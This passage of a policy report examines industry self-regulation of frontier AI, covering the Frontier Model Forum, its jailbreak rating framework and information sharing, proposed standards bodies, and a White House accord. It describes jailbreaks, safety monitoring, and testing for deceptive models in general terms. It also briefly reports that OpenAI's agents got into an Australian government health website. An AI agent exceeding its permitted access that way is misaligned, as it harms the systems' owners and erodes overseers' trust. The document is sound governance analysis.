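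A May 2025 brief on biological risks comes closer to a common rule, describing an emerging consensus on when a model's abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another brief, from March 2025, sorts test results into those that developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep to themselves. Neither brief commits a named company to follow it by a certain date.

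Publications like these could still gain force if a standards organisation adopted their ideas. Meserole told Congress about a project at INCITS, an American information technology standards committee, on managing the risks particular to frontier AI. A customer could require compliance with a formal standard in a contract, which it can hardly do with a list of emerging practices.

The forum's newest product could also support a rule. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework grades jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each jailbreak gets a score from zero to three on four questions:

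- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools don't?
- How many kinds of cyberattack does it help with?
- How little skill does it take to use?
- How easily could someone find it?

The score for the added capability matters most, because it limits how high or low the overall rating can go. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero on it, since criminals already sell that service. The baseline for comparison rises as technology improves, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The scheme resembles a draft that Anthropic had worked on with partners in its cybersecurity programme, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write the forum's version.

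The forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. A safety body could eventually require members to fix any jailbreak with the top rating by a set deadline, such as seven days. Without a deadline, two companies could agree that a flaw is critical and still leave it unfixed for a month.

Grants are easier to verify than guidance. The $12 million AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with money from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Companies, regulators and academics can use it.

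The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum took over and awarded the second round that November, so the programme survived. But it became less independent, because an organisation whose directors come from AI companies now decides who gets money to study the dangers of those companies' models. Outside donors only partly reduce that conflict of interest.

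### How the information-sharing agreement works

In July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum gave it the job of setting up secure ways to share information. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement 20 months later. In the meantime, staff arranged smaller exchanges. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how it made sure that the right researchers at other companies knew when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on malicious users.

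Suppose an engineer at one member company finds a jailbreak that gets several companies' models to explain how to make a nerve agent. Her company first has to establish that the agreement, which covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, applies to the jailbreak. It does, because the jailbreak counts as a flaw. The company then decides whether to share it, since the agreement allows sharing but does not require it. If the company decides to share, it sends the jailbreak to other members through the forum's confidential channel.

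Recipients can use the information only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including better safeguards, new tests, safety research and training to close known gaps. A recipient could add the jailbreak to its own tests or block similar prompts, but it couldn't use the information to make its model generally better at chemistry or to warn customers against using the rival that reported it.

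Lawyers and the members' technical experts spent about a year working out the terms. The forum mentions arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't describe them. A contract can forbid a company to misuse a rival's secrets, but it can't exempt either company from antitrust law. Meserole told Congress that the industry needs clearer guidance on what it may share under antitrust and export control rules. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public, which was the issue in the 1992 case about INPO's reports.

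In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had "successfully shared" information under the agreement, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The forum had used some of it to develop guidance and test data for questions about subjects such as viruses or hacking, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It planned to try the arrangement with frontier developers outside the forum. In May, the forum said the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

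Neither announcement gives a number or describes a case, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members shared, whether one company supplied nearly all of them, how long the others took to fix their models, or what members chose to withhold. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the two announcements that followed did little to clarify them.

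The forum has good reason not to publish jailbreaks, but it could publish totals, as GIFCT does for its fingerprints. It could also publish the number of members that sent reports and the median time recipients took to fix a flaw. These figures, like the number of reports in each category, would help attackers very little.

Such figures would be most revealing for the category on dangerous capabilities. Members gain from exchanging jailbreaks, since the same trick often works on several models. But a developer that tells rivals its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack also shows them how advanced the model is. Members therefore have a strong commercial reason to report other people's attacks but not the dangerous capabilities they find in their own models.

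The forum wants to keep this voluntary channel separate from any legal duty to report incidents to a government. Companies would share less if telling other members about a minor problem automatically triggered a report to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, but the separation works only if something else makes companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a developer could tell its rivals about a dangerous failure without informing the government or the public.

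### Protecting models from copying

In April 2026, the forum's members began using it to counter unauthorized distillation, a use that also protects their revenue. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a larger one. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Competitors can also do it without permission, by sending a company's model huge numbers of questions and training on the replies.

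City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun exchanging information through the forum about rivals that copied their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, described the exchange as a planned defence against Chinese industrial espionage. City AM put more emphasis on the financial harm, because cheap copies make it harder for American companies to charge for access.

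There is also a real safety argument against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the copied model for anyone to download, nobody can cut off a user who abuses it. The argument is much weaker when a competitor keeps the copy on its own servers and guards it as carefully as the original.

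The forum published that brief on 23 February 2026. Anthropic published an account of distillation attacks the same day, and Google and OpenAI had both raised the problem 11 days earlier. The timing suggests that the forum's largest AI developers can quickly put a subject on its agenda when that subject affects their business.

The sharing agreement probably covers the exchange, because unauthorised use of a model can count as a threat. But recipients are allowed to use what they learn only for safety and security, and members apparently decide for themselves whether stopping a cheaper competitor qualifies. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so the legal position was evidently still unsettled in June.

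A commercial interest can strengthen a safety body. If a member recognises a network of fake accounts and warns the others, all of them can block it, so each has a reason to assign good engineers to the work and keep paying its fees. Those engineers get to know one another, and the channel they use every week to report copying will be ready when someone has to send an urgent warning about a biological threat. GIFCT has held together partly because its database is useful to members in this way.

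The same interest in stopping copying can also displace the forum's other work. The forum has a small budget, so staff who work on copying have less time for dangerous capabilities. Success against copying may also make the whole agreement look healthy even if members share nothing that would embarrass them. A body that helps established companies obstruct cheaper competitors will also find it harder to persuade regulators that it isn't a cartel.

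On balance, the work on copying makes the forum more likely to survive, but it doesn't show that the forum has authority over its members, because it requires no sacrifice from them. Separate figures for each category of information would show whether this work does more to sustain the forum or to divert it. If reports about copying multiplied while reports about members' own dangerous models stayed near zero, commercial interest would have diverted the forum.

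### Broader membership, shared tests and evaluators

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI admits charities, universities and news organisations as well as companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. Its income in 2024 was about $9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a tax filing. The Forum received about a third of that in its 2025 financial year.

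In 2023 the partnership published guidance on deploying large AI models safely and a set of practices for AI-generated media. Companies that backed the media practices agreed to publish case studies of how they applied them. The case studies give outsiders more to examine than a signature alone, but the companies wrote them about themselves. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the partnership in 2020 because it hadn't seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes. Broad membership can make a body's advice more legitimate, but campaigners who join can't force companies to follow it.

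MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and academics, produces shared tests and became known for benchmarks that compare how fast computers run AI software. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps part of the test secret so that developers can't simply train their models to pass.

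MLCommons's newer jailbreak benchmark measures the "resilience gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. A model that answered safely 95 per cent of the time in normal use and 75 per cent of the time under attack would have a gap of 20 percentage points. In an update on version 0.7, MLCommons (2026) said its remaining priorities included covering every type of attack in its classification and building attacks that others can reproduce and audit.

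A shared benchmark lets outsiders compare companies on the same scale, which the forum's reports don't allow. It could also give AI developers an agreed measure of failure, which nuclear operators had and AI developers lack. But MLCommons can't stop a company from releasing a model with a bad score, and a good score on ordinary chatbot hazards is weak evidence about whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

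Two newer groups work on other parts of the problem. The Appia Foundation develops specifications, so like any standards organisation it depends on others to require their use. The AI Evaluator Forum brings together third-party evaluators, including METR and Transluce, and has drawn up minimum conditions for their independence, their access to models and the openness of their reports. If every respected evaluator refused to work on worse terms, a developer couldn't get a lenient test by threatening to hire someone else. As in Gujarat, though, a single credible-looking evaluator outside the group could undermine this by accepting whatever terms the client offers.

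### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

None of these bodies publishes a record of whether its members keep their promises. Outside researchers have tried to check this themselves, beginning with the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023. These covered eight subjects, including testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and labels for AI-generated content.

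In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

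The scores measure what companies had made public. A company that scored zero on security may protect its model weights badly, or it may protect them well and keep the details secret from potential thieves. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Companies could object, with some merit, that they never agreed to the researchers' stricter reading, but that objection also suggests that promises this vague can't bind anyone.

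The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because, in Brinks and colleagues' terms, it estimates only the outcome with the promise, not the outcome without it. OpenAI, for example, might have published just as much without making the White House commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers fewer companies but more of their conduct. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts used public documents and companies' survey answers to grade eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai got a D. No company got above a D for its control plans.

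The institute's notes on incident reporting show that such a grade can rest on what researchers could find and what companies told them. The researchers found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had a broad commitment to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection, but the researchers found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Z.ai said in the survey that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this. That is good practice if true, but the answer came from the company itself.

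Companies can fairly complain that they lose marks in the index for not disclosing information as well as for bad conduct. Experts also reduce very different kinds of evidence to one letter grade, and another panel might grade more generously. The institute isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Still, a developer that thinks its grade is unfair can publish the missing information.

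The grades give little support to the idea that the Frontier Model Forum improves its members' safety practices. Three of the four graded members received the highest grades, but they already had some of the best-known safety programmes before the Forum existed. Meta had been a member for a year and a half and got the same grade as xAI, which had never joined. Meta is only one case, but its grade is what we would expect if membership reflects a company's existing habits more than it improves them.

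### The forum on the five tests

There is no clear evidence that the forum has changed its members' practice. It reports improvements from information sharing, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, but it gives no before-and-after figures. The safety frameworks that members now publish are also weak evidence of its influence. Anthropic and OpenAI had versions in 2023, a year before the forum's brief on what such a framework should contain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, but they had promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would do so by then. xAI, which is not a member, had made the same promise and published a draft that month.

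The Frontier Model Forum partly passes the test on procedure. Its staff run regular expert meetings on biological risks and have operated the sharing channel for more than a year. Its *Privacy Notice* explains how it handles personal data in this work, which a purely ceremonial scheme would have little need to do. To pass fully, the procedure must also affect what members do, and only members can currently see whether it does.

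The forum fails the test of authority, since no powerful member is known to have obeyed a decision it didn't like. The forum can't order a company to share information about a flaw, fix it or delay a model, so the lack of such a case is due to the forum's design rather than its youth. Three of the four founders seem to recognise this gap, as they reportedly plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI to set and enforce rules.

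The forum is only partly independent of its members. If all six pay equal fees, it could lose one and keep five-sixths of its income, but it still depends on the six as a group, and their representatives fill its board. It fails more clearly on access to information. Each company decides what to disclose, and nobody at the forum can walk into a member's offices and ask for a file, as INPO's president did at Philadelphia Electric.

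The forum has kept all its founders, and Meserole has run it since October 2023, so it is unknown whether it could survive a serious shock such as a change of leader or the exit of a large member. It kept working, and its income grew, after the administration that had sought the 2023 commitments left office in January 2025. That is mildly encouraging, because a body that existed only to hold off regulation might have faded once the threat receded. But staying in the forum required little of its members. A harder test would come if the forum told one of its largest members to withhold a finished model and the company had to choose between the launch and its membership.

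## The plan for a frontier AI standards authority and the forces around it

In June 2026, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. On 14 July he proposed a permanent body to handle such cases. It would eventually be able to keep a model off the American market, which the Frontier Model Forum cannot do.

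### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that the United States should set up a standards body modeled on FINRA. The government would oversee it, and AI companies would provide most of its funding, enough to hire top researchers and pay for large-scale tests. He told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

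The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model that scored above the threshold, open or closed, would count as frontier-class, whether its developer was American or foreign. The developer would share the model for review before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. Companies would help write the tests at first, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

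Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Developers would share models "up to 30 days before release", which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the same proposal as asking for at least 30 days, which is much stricter. Whoever drafts the authority's standards will have to choose between the two readings, and members that release models quickly have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

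The passing mark is hard to set. Suppose that in 2027 the mark is 70 and a model scoring 75 can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A year later the leading models score 90, and the body raises the mark to 85 to stay focused on the frontier. A new company's model that scores 75 is now exempt from review, although it is as dangerous as a model with that score was the year before, unless defences have improved. A fixed mark would avoid this, but it would cover more small developers every year as the same abilities became cheaper to build.

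Hassabis's rivals were surprisingly receptive to the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, the heads of Microsoft and Box endorsed it, and even Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. But they disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the start. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

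Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he told Kahn that it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis wants the tests to prove effective before the scheme becomes mandatory, but he has not set a date or said who would judge them. If the companies are the judges, they may never decide that the tests are good enough to become binding.

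The proposal also relies on foreign developers wanting American customers, because they would have to submit their models to get them. But TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Kahn adds that a government building a model for its own army wouldn't care about access to the American market.

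### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks it looked as if Washington would adopt the idea. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI standards body under the SEC, the agency that oversees FINRA. Kahn explains the odd choice of a financial regulator by saying that only the SEC has explicit authority from Congress to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This is an overstatement, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and in 2020 Congress created a private authority for horse racing whose rules need the approval of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Still, each of these arrangements required an act of Congress, which an executive order can't replace.

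The order was never issued. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of American press reports, the White House had drafted one, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and the two explanations could both be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

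The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei published an essay in September calling on developers to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and reported that it would have no government oversight.

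| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | None |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Board | Independent majority | Not announced |
| Testing | The body tests models, with federal help | Undecided |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, then a condition of sale in the US | No enforcement powers announced |

The companies still compare the planned authority to FINRA, but the plan no longer has the backing in federal law that FINRA has. Congress may still provide it later, since an authority with working tests would give lawmakers something to build on.

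### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would have four tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third task could achieve a lot because the White House commitments of 2023 were so vague. A promise to protect model weights becomes checkable if the authority specifies, for instance, how many employees may copy them and who reviews the access records each month. A common definition of an incident would also help. If one developer reports every case in which a model leaves its test environment and another reports only those that harm an outsider, the first will appear more dangerous even though it is more careful.

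The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. A federal centre already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group think the centre has too few resources. They would like to supplement the government's tests, but nobody has settled how the authority and the centre would divide the work. Without its own tests, the authority would depend on what auditors tell it, but running them would require expensive computers and engineers whom its own members are trying to hire.

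Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but they could later if their models reach the threshold. The authority itself would set that threshold. The experiments in Amsterdam suggest that people are reluctant to found an organisation while a large player stays outside. Three companies seem ready to go ahead anyway, which counts in their favour, but so far they have agreed only to make plans.

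The plan's largest gap is enforcement, since no report describes what would happen to a member that broke a rule. In the condition for keeping a rule, F would then be whatever a company loses by leaving the authority. If membership brought a developer $20 million a year in contracts with cautious customers, and launching three weeks early were worth $200 million, even certain expulsion wouldn't deter the developer unless it counted ten years of that income with almost no discount for the wait.

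The names under discussion suggest that the founders want an authority that can reassure politicians of both parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) relays a report that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. 李 cautions that others on the list had heard nothing and might no longer be under consideration.

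Two candidates for scientific adviser have deeper technical knowledge but greater potential conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, so she could be advising a body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing centre. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified will have similar conflicts. The authority could handle them by requiring advisers to withdraw from decisions about their own organisations and by publishing each withdrawal.

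A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. This pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations. The remark carries some weight because the person had seen the previous attempt.

By early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but no company or major news outlet appears to have confirmed this. Hassabis had hoped it would be working before the end of the year, and the three companies were aiming for then or early 2027. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, remains chair of Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy.

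On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support a different document, the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended. One principle holds that AI developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape regulation, so they can help the authority only by keeping public attention on the subject.

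### The White House accord

If the authority can't punish its members, someone outside it might. The most prominent candidate is the administration, which persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a one-page accord on 29 September. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers: a company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks both, and independent members of the company's board oversee the results.

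The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, creates no certificate, puts no agency in charge of compliance and doesn't specify what an auditor should test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which overlaps with the planned authority's work, but the accord gives no private body any power over them.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the large developers, argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord is insignificant in Brinks and colleagues' sense, because companies can comply without changing anything. The claim is probably too sweeping, since auditing the controls around a model is different from evaluating the model itself. An auditor might check whether an alarm about a misbehaving model reached anyone with the power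 to stop the run, which few outsiders have been able to do.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force announced some when it met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet.

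These dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone reviewing it can look at whether each company has an auditor on January 1. Unfortunately, companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards that the auditors would apply. They will also write those standards themselves. The planned authority could help by providing one standard for all six companies, but it would have to exist by January.

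The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord has more force than its wording suggests. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry one out might face a case, even though the promise was voluntary. The FTC has already used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

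FTC enforcement would work better for specific promises than for vague ones. The FTC could check a company's claim that it has hired an external auditor, but it would struggle to disprove a statement that controls "should" be robust. It would also be punishing the false statement, not the unsafe model, so a company could avoid penalties by promising less, which is cheaper than testing properly. A joint body that wants the FTC to enforce its rules should therefore get each member to state publicly, in its own name, that it gives testers 30 days with the final version of every model.

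### The federal testing centre

The government's own AI testers are poorly equipped to enforce anything. Their centre, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

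The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and removed him within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. In November the centre still had no permanent head, it had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

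Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, and they may be right about the money. But a tester whose results nobody can read can't help customers or rival developers tell which companies are careful, or correct a joint body that becomes too lenient.

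CAISSI has no power to stop a release, and it gives none to private bodies. INPO could rely on a regulator that was able to close a reactor. The nearest equivalent in AI is the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June. The order showed that the government can impose a very large penalty quickly. But companies can't predict when it will do so, and nothing connects the penalty to a failed test or a broken rule of the planned authority, so a developer could lose access to its market whether or not it followed the standards. If officials announced that they would consider such an order whenever the authority reported a serious violation, the authority would gain much of the government backing that INPO had.

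### Bills and a foreign regulator

Some lawmakers have considered giving private bodies a formal role. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. A developer with a certified system would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The designated bodies would have had influence over developers because they could remove that defence by withdrawing a certificate.

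Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If the certificate halves that cost, it is worth $10 million a year, and the developer will accept rules that cost less than that. The Maloney Act gave members of NASD a similar kind of reward. But if several bodies could issue certificates, developers would tend to choose the most lenient, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Injured people would also lose some of their ability to sue, so a poor certificate could leave the public worse off than no certificate.

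California's AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let the public report their misconduct. The bill would have given no power to a private standards body. It might have competed with the authority's plan to decide which auditors are qualified, though the authority could ask more of them than the state did.

How much bills like these matter to the authority depends mainly on whether they specify whose tests and certificates count. A law that requires an audit by anyone independent creates business for auditors but not for a joint body. But if the law accepts only auditors the joint body has approved, that body gains power over every company the law covers, including those that never joined.

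Australia intends to keep enforcement with the government. On 10 November it announced that it would legislate safety requirements for frontier developers and propose a new regulator to enforce them (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would have to manage serious risks, let independent evaluators examine their models, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties". There is no draft law yet, and the government hasn't said when the rules would start or which models they would cover.

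The plan became more urgent after OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. A review published on the same day as the plan's announcement found the company's disclosure inadequate and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. A developer that wants to keep selling in Australia would have a reason to follow the law, although Australia is a small market and a company could withdraw a product from it. The announcement gives no power to a private body, but the regulator will need someone to carry out the independent evaluations, and it might accept those that meet the authority's standards.

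| Outside force | What it can do to a developer | Power it gives a private body |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Embarrass it for missing a deadline | None |
| FTC | Sue over a broken public promise | None |
| Export-control orders | Freeze its models | None |
| CAISSI | Test models that it chooses to share | None |
| SB 813, as introduced | Protect it from some lawsuits | Yes, if the state designates the body |
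| AB 1405, as introduced | Make its auditors enrol | None |
| Australia's planned regulator | Impose penalties, if parliament agrees | None announced |

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to use the same test for whether a model can design a virus should pass easily, because it leaves companies free to compete on everything else. An agreement not to release new models before June looks much more like a limit on output.

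Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can cooperate on safety, while OpenAI thinks they don't need one. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, if they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Developers probably don't need a waiver to share tests and define incidents, but they probably do to coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis listed as a possible task for his proposed body.

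Antitrust law may prohibit AI developers from agreeing to a pause, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group couldn't overrule it. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same argument. They could answer that the engineers banned price competition in general, whereas a pause would be short and tied to a specific danger, but they would still be taking a serious legal risk.

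A standards body can also be liable for what its members do in its name. In the 1970s, an executive at the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the reply suggested that a small competitor's device was unsafe. His company's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. An AI authority whose experts came from three large developers could face a similar claim if it failed a smaller company's model.

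Existing forms of antitrust protection are all incomplete. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but this doesn't stop private lawsuits. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation may owe if it follows open procedures and notifies the government, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that keep to the terms can use that approval as a defence in court. This comes closest to a waiver, but it would bring the government back into a plan that the companies had designed to work without it. Congress could also write an exemption, as it did for brokers.

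The present FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is less sympathetic to the companies' worries. According to AI Central, he has publicly described their safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat, that is, to shut out competitors by raising the cost of complying with rules. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over how they contained their agents and disclosed incidents. So the FTC, which Cato hopes will enforce the companies' promises, is also the agency most likely to be suspicious of their cooperation.

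The authority could survive Ferguson's suspicion if published rules and outside decision-makers help it prove in court that it isn't a cartel. An emergency in which several companies need to stop training within days would be harder to handle. If their lawyers have to work out then whether the companies may talk to each other, the danger will probably have passed or become much worse before they finish.

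### Meta's objection and Cohere's

Meta argues that each company should take responsibility for its own models, and there are good reasons for this view. The developer knows its systems best and can change them fastest. A shared certificate can also blur responsibility after an accident, because the company can say it passed the industry's test and the testers can say they only tested what they were given. The White House accord fits Meta's view well, since every layer except the auditor is part of the company, and the company hires the auditor.

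A company weighs mainly its own losses. If an accident would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the developer will spend too little on preventing it, even if careful people run the company. The chemical industry has a weaker record on pollution than on accidents, which fits this pattern. Company-level responsibility would be much stronger if courts could make a developer pay for all the harm it caused, but no company could pay for the worst accidents that Hassabis and Amodei have in mind.

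Companies can also remain responsible under a joint rule. INPO inspected the plants, and Philadelphia Electric's executives still lost their jobs. The authority could state that passing its tests doesn't excuse a developer from liability, though this would make the tests less attractive to members.

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, objects that the leading AI companies would write the rules to their own advantage. This could happen even if they acted in good faith, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would naturally base their idea of good safety practice on what they already do. Axios points out that such companies have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and start-ups don't. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.025 per cent of the income of a company that earns $20 billion,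 but 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

AI Central makes the sharper charge that the accord was a way to fix the rules in advance. The accord says that it may later make sense to put its measures into law. If Congress did so, the signatories would already comply, and everyone else would have to build what the signatories already had. But the same piece also complains that the accord demands almost nothing, and rules that weak seem unlikely to keep many competitors out. The charge would become more serious if the rules became stricter.

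Hassabis's answer was to exempt any model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and to give independent experts most of the board seats. The exemption addresses much of Cohere's concern if the threshold is high, but a growing company would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The authority could soften this by charging fees in proportion to revenue and lending staff to first-time applicants. The independent majority was part of the July proposal, but nobody has announced that the three companies will keep it.

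Writing the rules without the leading companies isn't practical, because they employ many of the people who understand the systems, but they could supply evidence without voting on the result. The browser makers' forum publishes each member's vote, which at least lets outsiders see who gained from a rule. The American audit board limits how many of its members can be accountants. Either practice would answer Cohere better than an assurance of good faith.

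### Who pays the evaluators, and what they may see

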